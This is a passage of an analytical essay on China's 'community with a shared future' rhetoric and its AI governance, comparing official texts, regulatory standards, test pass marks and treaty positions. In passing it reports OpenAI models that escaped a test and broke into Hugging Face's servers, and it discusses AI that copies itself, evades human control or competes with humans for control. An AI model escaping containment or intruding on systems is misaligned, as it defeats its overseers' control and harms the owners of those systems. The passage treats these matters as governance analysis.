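Sovereignty here means that a government has the final say inside its borders and that outsiders do not interfere. The idea owes little to the Chinese classics, since "all under heaven" was never a society of equal sovereign states. Hung (2025), in *Exploring China's cyber sovereignty concept and artificial intelligence governance model*, notes that China imported the concept and then used it to resist interference. China had reason to want this protection, because under treaties that foreign powers forced on it in the nineteenth century, their citizens in China answered to their own consuls instead of Chinese courts. Britain and the United States gave up this privilege only in 1943. In 1954 the new People's Republic wrote non-interference into an agreement with India, as one of the Five Principles of Peaceful Coexistence.

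This history helps to explain the clause in the 2023 Initiative requiring foreign suppliers of AI to obey local law. Unlike the consuls, a company that offers a chatbot abroad may not bring its home rules with it. If local law forbids a subject, the company must either make the chatbot avoid it or withdraw from the country.

Non-interference works badly when an accident in one country endangers the rest. After the reactor at Chernobyl exploded in April 1986, the Soviet government told the world nothing for more than two days, and engineers in Sweden discovered the disaster from radioactive dust on a worker's shoes. An AI that had copied itself out of a laboratory would leave no such physical trace, so other countries would have to rely on the host government to tell them or to let inspectors in.

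A defender could reply that a sovereign state can agree to inspection. China has done so under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets members demand an inspection of any site in another member's territory at short notice. So the commitment to sovereignty doesn't rule out a strict treaty, but it does allow governments to stay outside one, and those with something to hide would be the most likely to do so.

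### An equal right to develop

The official texts give every country a right to build and use AI, and call on rich countries to help poor ones exercise it. The argument for putting livelihood first is an old one in China. In the fourth century BC, Mencius told a king that people without a steady living won't keep steady hearts, and that a ruler who lets them fall into crime and then punishes them has set a trap for them. The modern source is the United Nations' 1986 Declaration on the Right to Development, which China supported and only the United States voted against. The declaration makes "the human person" the central subject of development, whereas the 2023 Initiative gives the equal right to develop and use AI to countries.

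The most obvious practical consequence concerns export controls on advanced chips. Xiao (2026), in *China's vision for global AI governance*, counts these among the barriers that are creating new digital divides, though she grants that every country has legitimate security concerns. She also lists rules that keep data inside a country. China has such rules itself and defends them as a matter of sovereignty, so its commitments to sovereignty and development can conflict.

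Xiao writes that for many poorer countries the uses of AI in health, schools and farming are "often more immediate than debates over frontier model governance". Most of the warnings about extinction concern frontier models, which are the most advanced ones. MIRI's memo also quotes Xiao on "existential risks". The two views are compatible, but it is the view about development that she presents as China's philosophy of governance.

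A right to develop a dangerous technology needs limits, and the Chinese texts barely mention any. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty sets such limits for nuclear technology. It recognises every party's "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, but the parties without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections. Safe and dangerous uses are harder to separate in AI, because a model that helps chemists to find medicines may also help them to find poisons. The treaty is also openly unequal, since it lets five states, including China, keep their nuclear weapons. A similar agreement on AI would probably preserve the lead of whoever was ahead, which the equal right to develop AI is meant to prevent.

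Chatham House raises a different problem, that nobody has agreed to pay. The 45-page white paper contains no major new financial commitment, and China's years of heavy state spending on the Belt and Road are over. Xi's offer of 5,000 training places a month later doesn't change this much. Chatham House adds, fairly, that China has never offered to finance a world order as the United States did after 1945. Still, a poor country may gain an equal right to computers and be unable to afford them.

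### The diversity of civilisations

Chinese officials treat differences between civilisations as an intrinsic good that a common order should protect. In *Cultural Diversity Leads to a Shared Future for the World*, an essay in *Qiushi*'s English edition, the historian Qian Chengdan (2019) calls diversity "the most essential and important characteristic of human civilization". He argues that, as the world has modernised, diverse cultures have taken on a common responsibility for building a shared home.

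For AI, this matters most when companies decide what counts as a good answer. They often train chatbots on people's ratings, so the raters' manners and opinions affect how a chatbot behaves everywhere. Chinese companies have the same problem abroad. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Chinese developer Baichuan has acknowledged that its models may not fully account for biases that matter outside China. A government that values its own civilisation therefore has a reason to want models trained in its own languages, and to resist a single worldwide standard for polite or harmless speech.

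But governments speak for civilisations in diplomacy, and they may silence part of what they represent. The Chinese ideal of harmony, for example, draws on Confucius's saying that a gentleman seeks harmony without sameness. An older contemporary, the minister Yan Ying, explained the difference to his duke by comparing harmony to a soup, which a cook makes by combining different ingredients, not by adding water to water. He was complaining about a courtier who agreed with everything the duke said, and he argued that a good minister points out what is wrong in a plan the ruler likes. Yan Ying was defending criticism of a government by its own people, but officials today apply the ideal to relations between countries, where it protects governments from criticism.

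### Common values and universal values

Xi first listed the common values of humanity at the United Nations on 28 September 2015. Huan (2023), writing in the *People's Daily*, presents them as the greatest possible convergence of interests among different systems, civilisations and countries. Makeham (2023), in *Chinese Philosophy and Universal Values in Contemporary China*, records that the authorities had already barred discussion of "universal values" in mainland universities in 2013, although prominent philosophers have gone on writing about the subject.

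Democracy and freedom appear among both the common values and the universal ones, but Wang Tingyou, a professor of Marxism at Renmin University, distinguishes the two sets in the Wilson Center's *Chinese Values vs. Western Values*. He says Westerners take universal values to be eternal and to apply to every nation and class. He describes common values as relative, changing and open to different interpretations across the world. Xi drew the practical conclusion in March 2023 when, according to the report by China's State Council, he asked countries to refrain from "imposing their own values or models on others".

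The change from universal to common values affects who may judge a government. A foreign journalist can correctly say that a government violates freedom if freedom is a universal value, but if it is a common value in Wang Tingyou's sense, the government can answer that its civilisation understands freedom differently.

Two governments can each appeal to every value on the list and still disagree about a chatbot's answer. Suppose a dam fails in a one-party state and kills two hundred people. A resident asks a foreign chatbot whether the government was to blame, and it replies that engineers had warned the ministry twice and the ministry had suppressed their report. The government orders the company to remove the answer, and the company's home government, which voters can vote out, objects.

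| Value | The home government's case | The one-party government's case |
|---|---|---|
| Peace | Anger is less dangerous in the open | The answer could start riots |
| Development | Engineers learn from failures they can discuss | Unrest drives investors away |
| Equity | Residents should know what foreigners know | A rich foreign company shouldn't shape local opinion |
| Justice | The families deserve the truth | An official inquiry should decide who is to blame |
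| Democracy | Citizens can't judge officials without the facts | The country's assembly made its own law on AI |
| Freedom | People may ask and read what they like | A nation should be free from foreign manipulation |

Some of these arguments are much better than others, but the list doesn't help anyone choose between them. If each state interprets the values for itself, the one-party government gets its way inside its borders, but that is because of the commitment to sovereignty and would have happened without the list.

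Leaving each government to interpret the words on the list makes some of them ambiguous rather than thin. A thin word still has to exclude something. "Justice" on the signs of Walzer's Prague marchers was thin, but it ruled out arbitrary arrest, even though the government they were marching against also spoke constantly of justice. "Peace" probably excludes something too, because hardly anyone could defend the conquest of a neighbour as one civilisation's understanding of peace. But if each government defines "democracy" and "freedom" for itself, they exclude almost nothing that it might wish to do at home.

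The words have a firmer meaning when Chinese officials use them about relations between states. Hung found that Chinese texts connected democracy and openness with shared interests and fair participation by developing countries, not with civil liberties. In that sense, democracy means that a few rich countries should not write the rules for everyone. This meaning is clear enough, but it is thick because it includes a contested view about who should rule. A Chinese academic article, *Common Values of Humanity*, argues that China's orientation on the common values can become humanity's. If so, a government that endorses the list today may later have to deal with a fuller Chinese account of what the words mean.

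Liberal countries also interpret freedom differently from one another. Germany bans Nazi symbols that the American constitution protects, though both governments believe in free speech. A German who thinks the law goes too far can take the case to the European Court of Human Rights, but an American has no comparable court abroad. Liberal countries therefore differ from China in degree, and the United States is closer to China than Germany is on review by an outside court.

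A state that cared only about survival could stay out of the quarrel over the dam, but it would have to get involved if the resident had asked whether a laboratory in the city had lost control of an AI and the government had ordered the same deletion. Other countries would urgently need that answer, regardless of how the host government's civilisation understood freedom.

### Wang Shuixing's Marxist version

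Some Chinese scholars give the shared-future phrase a meaning that diplomats avoid. In *The Internal Logic of Intelligent Society, a Community with a Shared Future*, a 2026 article on the Marxism Research Network, Wang Shuixing argues that AI may endanger human existence because of capitalism.

Wang begins with Marx's remark that workers needed time to learn to attack capital's use of machines rather than the machines themselves. He applies the same distinction to AI, and thinks people who fear it really fear its malicious use or its excessive use for profit. In his view, a machine's superiority at some task means no more than a bulldozer winning an Olympic medal for weightlifting.

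Wang then argues that capitalism can't make good use of AI. As machines replace workers, a few owners gain most of the wealth and more and more people become superfluous. Goods pile up because machines don't buy anything and the people who need the goods have no wages, so one crisis follows another. Under socialism, he says, the public would own the data and computing power, algorithms would express the people's collective will, and everyone would have time for science, art and learning. He concludes that only a socialist country can become a true "intelligent society".

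Marx contrasted the "illusory community" of a class society with a "real community" in which people own the means of production together and the state has withered away. The shared-future community is a stage between the two, and Wang writes that humanity can't skip it. He describes China's modernisation as the start of a new form of human civilisation, in which labour rules capital.

Wang quotes the usual diplomatic assurance that the shared future "is not about replacing one system with another". Yet he also expects the capitalist state to end up in a museum, and says that capitalism and the shared-future community run in opposite directions. He reconciles these claims by treating coexistence between the two systems as long but temporary. Poor countries can't all adopt socialist AI at once, he argues, so each should choose policies that suit its level of development. He therefore respects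 capitalism only as a system that will eventually disappear, whereas diplomats who promise to respect every system appear to mean it permanently.

Wang's theory is just as far from tianxia. Zhao Tingyang wants a world order that includes everyone, while Wang sees a struggle between classes, one of which has to disappear. Zhao also fears the superintelligent machine itself, but Wang fears its owners.

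Wang's demand for socialism is the weakest part of his case, and it fails the survival test. If a machine pursues a harmful goal and nobody can stop it, it makes no difference whether a company or a ministry paid for it. State ownership might remove the pressure to hurry for profit, but governments also hurry, as the Soviet and American governments did to build nuclear bombs. And many of China's best-known models come from private companies with investors. Wang's demand that states restrain companies racing for profit could pass the test, and many people who aren't Marxists would support it.

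### What the comparisons of policy texts found

Official statements fill thousands of pages, so anyone can pick out passages that suit a theory. Four studies have compared them more systematically. Hung and, separately, Siddiqui and colleagues compared China and the United States. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (Guo and Zhang, 2026) adds the European Union, and *No Fate But What We Make* (Schoch, 2026) adds the European Union and international organisations.

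| Study | Texts | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Hung | 689 official and semi-official texts on cyberspace and AI, up to November 2023 | 18 computer models that sort words into topics |
| Siddiqui and colleagues | 30 Chinese and 14 American documents, collected in April 2024 | Researchers classified 430 quotations by hand |
| Guo and Zhang | An unstated number of policy texts from 2023 to 2025 | A computer measured which words occur close together |
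| Schoch | 37 policy documents from 2016 to 2024 | A computer compared both wording and meaning |

Guo and Zhang reach the most pessimistic conclusion, that technical adjustments alone can't reconcile European, American and Chinese AI rules. In European texts "safety" is most closely associated with "health", in American ones with "robustness", and in Chinese ones *anquan* is associated with "stability". They infer that Europeans regulate AI as a product, Americans as a piece of engineering and Chinese officials as part of the social order, so the three governments use the same vocabulary for different things.

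The evidence for this is uneven. Guo and Zhang scored each pair of words on a scale from −1 to 1, where zero means that the words occur together only as often as chance would predict. "Health" scored 0.52 in the European texts, "robustness" 0.38 in the American texts and "stability" 0.24 in the Chinese texts. They counted with a fifteen-word window that moved through the text one word at a time, so a word used once falls into fifteen windows. "Robustness" falls into fifteen windows in the American texts, so it occurs there only once. "Stability" occurs about nine times in the Chinese texts, nearly always close to *anquan*. The European result is much firmer because it is based on 83 uses of "health". The Chinese result is plausible and fits what other scholars say. A single use of "robustness" is not enough to show that American officials mean engineering when they speak of safety.

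Schoch comes close to the opposite conclusion. He finds that the governments' vocabularies differ while their underlying concepts, especially on AI safety, ethics and standards, have grown more alike. He calls this "structured divergence" and thinks cooperation may be easier than the wording suggests. They disagree partly because Guo and Zhang examined the neighbours of a word, while Schoch also compared meanings across whole documents.

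Siddiqui and colleagues give the most useful evidence about survival, because they left out international declarations to see what each country says at home. They found strong overlap on making AI transparent to its users and reliable, and at least moderate overlap on every other major risk except privacy. Overlap was moderate on AI that copies itself or evades human control, with some concern in Chinese documents but far more in American ones. A Chinese draft standard mentioned the use of AI to make chemical or biological weapons, but a later draft removed the reference. A state-linked institute tested models for help with hazardous chemicals, but classed the topic under "content security", alongside gambling and pornography.

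These findings support the view that Chinese officials thought about AI mainly in terms of order and content, at least until 2024. But the comparison has limits. The team settled disagreements by discussion and did not measure how often its members agreed. Much of the American material came from President Biden's executive order on AI, which his successor has since revoked, and 13 of the 30 Chinese documents came from companies.

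Hung's study found that the texts about AI centred on ethics, security, equal participation and a shared destiny, and that sovereignty did not form a topic. This fits a theory of justice between states better than a simple wish for control. Sovereignty was prominent in the texts about cyberspace, as expected, because he searched for texts with terms such as "cyber sovereignty". The study therefore supports a view based on sovereignty less than it seems to at first, even though Hung concludes that China is extending its ideas about controlling the internet to AI.

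All four collections end before Xi's speech of July 2026 and the *Qiushi* essay that November, so none can show whether the concern with survival has grown since. Two governments that mean different things by "safety" could still sign the same rule, such as the Beijing scientists' red line against AI that copies itself without human approval.

### Whose interests a warning serves

Dong Ting, of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, argues in *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?* (2025) that one explanation for the American emphasis on loss of control is that American companies benefit from it. She had watched the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton warn a Shanghai audience that AI might threaten human survival. Officials and scientists from many countries nodded, but their countries then went back to competing. Dong asks why even a threat to survival can't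 unite humanity.

She answers that countries compete to define the risk itself. Nobody can yet prove whether unemployment, discrimination or a takeover by superintelligence is the greatest danger, so whoever defines the danger gains power over the rules. Talk of "existential risks" from "frontier models" draws attention to Silicon Valley's systems and makes American technology companies "both sources of danger and essential partners in control". She adds that companies emphasise the dangers they are best at handling, and mentions OpenAI's work on alignment and Anthropic's "constitutional AI".

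Dong applies the same analysis to her own country. She treats China's claim that AI safety is a global public good as another narrative, one that challenges Western dominance. She also says that solid research and safeguards remain essential however people define the risk.

Her suspicion is reasonable when the proposed remedy benefits the company giving the warning. If a law required tests that only three or four firms could afford, those firms might welcome it. But a company that profits from a warning may still be right about the danger, and many of the warnings call for measures that would cost the companies dearly. One is a halt to the development of superintelligence, which would stop the product that makes American companies so valuable. Zeng Yi, who has no American company to protect, discussed such a halt in the *People's Daily*.

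Dong's remedy fits some risks much better than others. She wants "competitive governance laboratories", in which countries try different rules and learn from the results. That could work well for privacy or for labels on AI-made pictures, where a bad rule does limited harm and other countries can avoid copying it. It would be a poor way to learn about an AI that might kill everyone, since a single failure could leave nobody to learn from it.

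### The same test for Western demands

Western warnings about survival often come with other demands. In a January 2025 essay, Dario Amodei, who would later call for slower AI development, defended limits on chip sales to China, partly as a way to keep the United States and its allies ahead. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) identifies an "AI nationalism" in the US Senate's hearings on AI in 2023 and 2024, the belief that American companies are building technology that promotes their country's culture, values and interests. Several senators hoped that American AI would reinforce American values, and one speaker complained that China wanted its AI to reinforce the Communist Party's core values.

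The table applies the survival test to demands of this kind.

| Demand | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Keep advanced chips from China so that democracies stay ahead | Fails | The country in the lead can lose control too |
| Keep advanced chips from any laboratory that refuses safety inspections | Passes | Stops reckless projects, whoever runs them |
| Build AI that carries American values | Fails | Humanity could survive with other values |
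| Protect what AI writes as free speech | Fails | A liberty that humanity could survive without |
| Guard the files of powerful models against theft | Passes | A thief could remove the safeguards |
| Stop any group from using AI to rule the world permanently | Doubtful | People might live on without any say in their future |

Export controls are the hardest case. The 2023 Initiative's clause on supply failed the test because it would forbid even limits meant for safety. A general permission to limit sales also fails, because it would allow limits that serve only to keep a country ahead. Defenders of the present controls say that a lead gives American laboratories time to be careful. That would be a survival reason if the laboratories used the time that way. But according to a 2025 report for the World Internet Conference, controls have failed to stop AI from spreading and have made countries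 less willing to cooperate on safety. Somebody who wanted only to survive would need to know which of these factual claims is true.

American policy comes close to the thought experiment of removing the danger. Siddiqui and colleagues recount that chip controls began under President Trump in 2020 and that the Biden administration expanded them four times. Trump's second administration then avoided the word "safety", and Vice-President Vance declared that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. The administration talked of simplifying the controls, but not of ending them. So fear of an uncontrolled AI can't be the main reason for the controls or for China's objection to them.

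A supporter of democratic leadership could answer that a dictatorship with superintelligence might never fall, and that this would be nearly as bad as extinction. That danger is real, but a company or an elected president with superintelligence could also make their power permanent. The argument therefore supports a rule that nobody may acquire such power, and a Chinese official could sign that rule even if they suspected that it was the Americans who needed restraining.

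Democratic leadership could even work against survival if governments made it a condition for taking part. *Shaping AI's Future?*, which predates the 2023 Initiative, argues that geopolitics and liberal democratic values had left China little room in the early institutions for governing AI. Even if China's government deserves no better, a safety agreement that admitted only democracies would leave out one of the two countries most able to build the systems it was supposed to control.

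## The case that the phrase serves the Party and Chinese influence

A government may defend the equality of states out of belief or because the principle is useful. Sceptics think usefulness explains most of what China's leaders say about a shared future. They claim that the phrase wins China influence abroad and, separately, that when Chinese officials ask for AI to stay under control, they mean the Communist Party's control. Either claim could be true without the other. A government might use AI safety to win friends in Africa and still sincerely fear that AI will escape human control, or it might care only about keeping power at home and not about influence abroad.

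### Influence abroad

Nathan and Zhang (2022), in *'A Shared Future for Mankind'*, compare the rhetoric of Xi's foreign policy with the reality. They find that the phrase's "smooth surface" covers several layers of meaning, some of which contradict one another. For example, Chinese officials use it to present China both as one developing country among many and as something more.

A contradiction like this would be a defect in a treaty, but it can help a slogan appeal to different audiences. The president of a poor country may see China as a fellow victim of Western rules, while her finance minister sees a rich lender. The Jamestown Foundation, an American research group, also compares China's words with its conduct in discussing the country's white paper on global governance. In the paper, Beijing claims to protect the system that limits the spread of nuclear weapons, yet it has recently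 come to accept a nuclear-armed North Korea. Few diplomatic demands are as purely about survival as stopping the spread of nuclear weapons, so if China's government will relax that demand for a neighbour, it might also relax one about AI.

Nadège Rolland, who spent two decades as a China analyst for the French government, thinks the phrase expresses a plan for a world order that would suit China's interests and status better than the present one. The phrase is one of the official formulations, or *tifa*, that the Party uses to tell members its line. Tobin likewise warned China watchers against dismissing it as empty propaganda.

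China's leaders have never described the world order they want in detail, so Rolland's main report, *China's Vision for a New World Order* (2020), studies what Party strategists and theorists write for one another. She acknowledged the limits of this method in testimony to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. She said that only an objection to the prevailing system is plain to see, and that the rest takes "some degree of informed speculation". According to the Hoover Institution's summary of her report, the Party uses "discourse power", roughly the power to set the terms in which others discuss an issue, to discredit liberal ideas. Rolland expects the result to be a partial, loose and malleable Chinese hegemony.

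Chatham House (2025) is more certain than Rolland. It says the "only possible" interpretation of the 2023 white paper on the shared future is that China wants an alternative to an American-led order. The white paper does express that wish, but a government that wants a different order can also want to survive. Kewalramani argues more cautiously in *China's Vision for World Order* that China wants to keep existing institutions but rewrite the norms behind them.

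For AI, the evidence of a bid for influence is strong. In the DigiChina forum on Xi's July 2026 speech, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China described WAICO as a counterweight to Western-led bodies and a way to move the Global South onto Chinese AI. Free Chinese models are popular, and America offers few cheap open ones, so she thinks China has a rare chance to make other countries depend on its technology. Xi is betting that governments which can't afford the best American models and dislike following rules they didn't write will prefer China's alternative. Schaefer wants to see more countries join WAICO before she believes the bet is working.

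Johanna Costigan, an editor at DigiChina, pointed out that Xi's lines about cultural diversity are meant for an audience outside Washington. Most countries have no leading AI laboratory, and their leaders have good reason to listen to someone who promises not to leave them behind. But she doubts that Beijing would keep its promises where they conflict with its politics. Taiwan is building a language model from its own government data, minority languages and the traditional characters that the mainland has simplified. If China's government cared about cultural diversity in AI for its own sake, it would welcome this model, but Costigan finds it hard to imagine Beijing doing so.

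A *People's Daily* commentary of August 2026 uses a story about AI danger to promote Chinese AI. Meng Fanzhe begins with the OpenAI models that escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face's servers. When the company's engineers tried to analyse the attack, he writes, several closed models couldn't help because of their safeguards, so the engineers completed the analysis with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model running on their own machines. Meng then turns to the safety benefits of open source, the 2023 Initiative, WAICO, flood warnings in Pakistan and smart farms in Brazil. He has a point about the engineers, since defenders need tools that will analyse malicious code, but he doesn't mention that attackers can use such tools too.

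The first claim is therefore largely right. But it explains the demands about development, culture and open source much better than those about control, which appeal less to governments that mainly worry about being left behind.

Xiaomeng Lu, of the consultancy Eurasia Group, told the forum that decision-makers in Beijing treated the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem when Chinese models lagged. In her view, now that the models are near the frontier, China's leaders have a reason to show foreign customers and governments that they share the world's worries. Lu leaves open whether the change is "strategic or opportunistic", and whether action will follow. One way to find out is to check China's domestic rules for its AI laboratories, which foreigners rarely read. Officials should be tightening those rules if they have come to fear the laboratories' models, whereas if they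 mainly want to impress an audience, they will give warnings in speeches and leave the rules much as they were.

### The vocabulary of control

The second claim depends partly on four Chinese terms. *Anquan* means both safety and security, which makes it easy to shift from one meaning to the other. In June 2026 a *People's Daily* article called AI a key variable in national security and then quoted Xi on guarding against its risks, treating AI safety and state security as a single subject.

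*Kekong* means "controllable", but doesn't specify who has control. Rebecca Arcesati, of the Mercator Institute for China Studies in Berlin, told the DigiChina forum that it can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. In 2014, China's banking regulator told banks to adopt "secure and controllable" equipment, and foreign suppliers complained that this meant Chinese equipment.

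*Shikong*, "loss of control", can describe a car skidding or a crowd that stops obeying the police. Xi used the term in July when discussing measures that must keep pace with AI, so Arcesati thinks he probably meant AI systems that misbehave. A sceptic would find this term harder to dismiss than "controllable", because a chatbot that criticises the Party is usually doing what a user asked.

Arcesati also points to an essay published in the Party's theory journal the day before the speech. Taken at face value, the essay suggests that the Party has a broad idea of human control of AI, which includes preserving people's judgment and power. By that standard, a doctor who approves whatever a diagnostic program recommends has lost control, even though she could overrule it at any time. This worry is about more than the Party's rule, and it is also quite different from the Western worry about superintelligence.

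The last term is Xi's "inherent and secondary risks", which Arcesati took as a possible sign that Xi worries about flaws in the design of models. Later official usage makes this less likely. The *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), from China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, distinguishes risks inherent in the technology, risks that arise when people apply it, and secondary risks from its wider effects. Zhang Hongshi, who heads the Guangxi Academy of Social Sciences, explained Xi's words in the *People's Daily* on 1 December 2026. His examples of inherent and application risks were false answers, misuse of data and deepfakes. He put systems that get out of control under secondary risks, together with malicious abuse. An official who mentions "inherent" risks may therefore mean only problems such as chatbots giving false answers.

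Even political concerns can be counted as AI risks. Ma Jun (2026), in *生成式AI加速演进,新挑战怎么防* ("As generative AI speeds up, how can we guard against new challenges?"), reported for the *Global Times* on a cybersecurity meeting in Chengdu. His list of problems arising from generative AI's inherent defects puts "ideological infiltration" between the abuse of AI's abilities and flaws in the models.

The words alone don't show whether the second claim is true. Xi's *shikong* sentence is good evidence that he meant machines, but "safe and controllable" fits almost any view of whom AI threatens.

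### The state security minister's list

Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, runs China's main intelligence service, which also protects the Party's rule at home. On 13 September 2026 he published an article on AI in the journal of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. Cowhig has translated it into English. The article lists six risks, which the table takes from the Chinese text in their original order.

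| | Risk | What Chen Yixin describes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Political security | Hostile forces use fakes and automated accounts to spread political rumours and stir up conflict |
| 2 | Cyberattack | Models such as Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber make it cheap to find and exploit flaws |
| 3 | Spying and leaks | Foreign agencies harvest data, and Chinese users feed secrets to foreign AI |
| 4 | Monopoly | Some countries restrict technology in the name of national security |
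| 5 | Social order | Opaque algorithms, poisoned data, and laws that can't keep up |
| 6 | War | Whoever senses, judges and strikes more precisely gains the initiative |

Chen Yixin puts political security first on his list of risks. He writes that the rumours directly threaten China's political system and ideology, and mentions that more than 500 million people in China already use AI products. Neither human survival nor loss of control is on the list. The second and sixth risks could affect survival, since an attack on a power grid or a machine's mistake in battle could start a major war, but he treats the sixth mainly as a contest that somebody will win. Earlier in the article, he gives eight guidelines. The first is that AI is a strategic industry, and the third is Xi's call to consider the well-being of all humanity.

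Halter (2026), in *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA* ("Xi's great fear of AI"), presents the article as evidence for the sceptical view. Halter observes that Chinese leaders stayed discreet while American company heads were calling for slower development, and that the Party worried most about its hold on politics.

The article does show what one powerful ministry fears, and that fear predates the article. Liu's *From AI to data leaks, cyber dangers threaten China's infrastructure* reports that Chen Yixin had already called rumours the most prevalent hazard online. When he surveyed all of China's security threats in April 2026, he put foreign-backed subversion first, according to Trivium China's *China's spy chief lays out threat landscape* (2026).

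But Chen Yixin is the minister of state security, so he would naturally put state security first. He doesn't say that he ranked the six risks by importance, although the order is probably deliberate. The day after his article appeared, TC260 published Framework 3.0 under the guidance of the regulator whose journal had printed the article. Martin (2026), in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*, notes that the framework identifies loss of control as a core risk. Someone who read only Chen's list would therefore think Chinese officials ignore runaway AI, when the framework alone would suggest it is one of their main concerns.

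### What regulators test

Binding rules are better evidence of priorities than lists, because companies must spend money to obey them. China's central rules on chatbots are the interim measures for generative AI, which the Cyberspace Administration and six other agencies put into force on 15 August 2023. Article 4 requires AI services to uphold the "core socialist values", an official list of twelve that includes prosperity, democracy, patriotism and friendliness. They may not produce content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system or damages the country's image. A company whose service could sway public opinion must also pass a security assessment and register its algorithm.

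A technical standard issued by TC260 in February 2024 explains how to pass, and a national standard adopted its categories and pass marks in November 2025. The TC260 standard lists 31 risks in five groups. A company must write at least 2,000 test questions, including at least 50 for each risk in the first two groups and at least 20 for each of the others. The last column of the table applies the survival test.

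| Group | Risks | Fewest questions | What a government that cared only about survival would keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaches of core socialist values, such as subversion, separatism and obscenity | 8 | 400 | At most the risk about promoting terrorism and extremism |
| Discrimination | 9 | 450 | Nothing |
| Commercial wrongs, such as stolen trade secrets | 5 | 100 | Nothing |
| Harm to other people's rights, such as privacy and reputation | 7 | 140 | At most the risk about physical and mental health |
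| Bad answers in sensitive uses, such as medicine, automatic control and vital infrastructure | 2 | 40 | Both |

At most four of the 31 risks would remain, and a company could cover them with as few as 110 questions.

The pass marks also suggest that the tests are meant to control political speech rather than prevent catastrophes. Assessors draw at least 300 questions from a set that the model ought to refuse, and it passes if it refuses 95 per cent of them. A model could answer 15 of 300 forbidden questions and still go on sale. That failure rate is tolerable for rude remarks about a leader, which a censor can delete, but one good answer about how to make a plague might be enough to kill millions. The model must also answer at least 95 per cent of a set of ordinary questions, some of them about China's political system and history, so a company can't pass by making its chatbot refuse all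 political questions.

A failure in the table is not necessarily a sign of one-party rule. Large parts of the European Union's AI Act would fail too, because they protect consumers and people's rights. Only the first group supports the sceptics, since a liberal government would have no use for several of its items.

The 2023 measures also don't apply to AI that a company develops or uses without offering it to the public in China. This gap matters more for human survival than anything the measures forbid, because a model could copy itself out of a laboratory before its public release. The 2024 version of the standard did advise companies to be careful with AI that might deceive people, copy itself or alter itself, but it set no test for any of this.

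Version 2.0 of TC260's framework, from September 2025, made "preventing loss of control" one of its principles. The secondary risks it describes include a future AI that gathers resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware and competes with humans for control, which is close to what Western researchers fear. In the preface to version 3.0, TC260 writes that AI has already begun to speed up its own improvement, and that people should watch whether its pace and direction will go beyond what they can predict and control. But on the next page, TC260 makes innovation and development the "first priority".

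The frameworks are non-binding guidance. In 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) ("AI safety governance, upgraded again!"), the legal scholar Wen Yuheng compared version 3.0 to a ruler that regulators can use to measure companies. That may give it some force, because a Chinese company would be unwise to annoy its regulator, but it is still much weaker than a test that companies must pass before they can sell anything.

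The revised Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, combines the two kinds of control. A new article on AI calls for better monitoring and assessment of risks, according to Zhang Linghan in the *Global Times*. The law also now states that cybersecurity work upholds the leadership of the Communist Party.

If regulators aimed only at survival, they would keep the monitoring, the emergency plans and some form of registration, and drop the clause about the Party and most of the chatbot tests. They would also turn the advice about loss of control into law and apply it first to work inside laboratories. At present, the rules with the most force mainly protect political and social order, while those about runaway AI are mainly advisory. On this evidence, the second claim is largely right about current Chinese law, even if it is wrong about what Xi meant by *shikong*.

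Timing partly explains this. The chatbots of 2023 could embarrass the Party but couldn't escape human control, so officials regulated the danger they faced. The compulsory national standard on the safety of AI agents, which Meng lists among the rules the authorities have started work on, will be more revealing. If it requires tests for self-copying and deception, it will partly answer Lu's question about whether action will follow the words.

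### Fearing two things at once

Even if the sceptics are right that China's leaders talk about AI safety for their own advantage, AI could still be dangerous and an agreement with them could be worth having. Safety measures adopted for selfish reasons can reduce risk, but they are less reliable if the incentive might disappear. Chinese support for human control could weaken, for example, if it depended on impressing foreign customers who later lost interest. Inspection is a sensible precaution, and a cautious government would want it even with a sincere partner.

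An AI that nobody could control would end the Party's rule along with everyone else's, so even a leader who cared only about staying in power would want to prevent it. Some steps, such as guarding powerful models against theft, both protect the Party's power and reduce the risk of losing control of AI. An official who calls for keeping AI "under human control" may therefore be sincere, even if he means control by the Party.

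A government's fear of disaster can still conflict with its fear of public alarm. On 3 January 2020 police in Wuhan reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang for spreading rumours after he had warned colleagues about a new virus. Officials in Wuhan had good reason to fear an epidemic, but they also feared public alarm, and that fear delayed the warning. An engineer who announced that her company's model had escaped might be accused of breaking the rule against false and harmful information, or Chen Yixin's Ministry of State Security might see her as a source of political rumours. A government that cared only about human survival would protect her. A law that let such engineers speak would do more than another speech to persuade others to believe Chinese leaders' warnings about loss of control.

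Defenders of China can also reply that Western governments use the language of safety strategically. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in 2025, partly to show that it would focus on threats to the country. The state television presenter who interviewed Wen complained that an American technology executive had both called for slower AI development and described a Chinese lead as a risk to American national security. The complaint is fair, but the safety of the engineer in China still depends on Chinese law.

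## Can agreement on survival be separated from the rest? The record since 2023

Since 2023 China's government has signed some international texts about AI, sponsored others and declined a few. Each of the three readings predicts different choices, so this record helps to test them.

If China's leaders fear for human survival, they should be willing to sign texts that deal only with dangerous AI, even with the United States and even if they get nothing else in return. If they care more about justice between states, they should insist on terms about sovereignty and development and hold back from texts without them. If they mainly want influence, they should cooperate where China leads or where poorer countries are watching, and avoid texts that rivals wrote.

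These predictions often overlap. A resolution on training for poor countries would appeal to China whether it wanted justice or influence, so sponsoring one doesn't show which it wanted. The best test is how China responds to a safety text that offers it neither an audience nor a concession. The last column of the table gives the reading that best fits what China did.

| Date | Text or event | China | United States | Best fit |
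|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2023 | Bletchley Declaration on the most advanced AI | Signed | Signed | Survival, weakly |
| May 2024 | Seoul ministers' statement on severe risks | Attended, did not sign | Signed | Influence |
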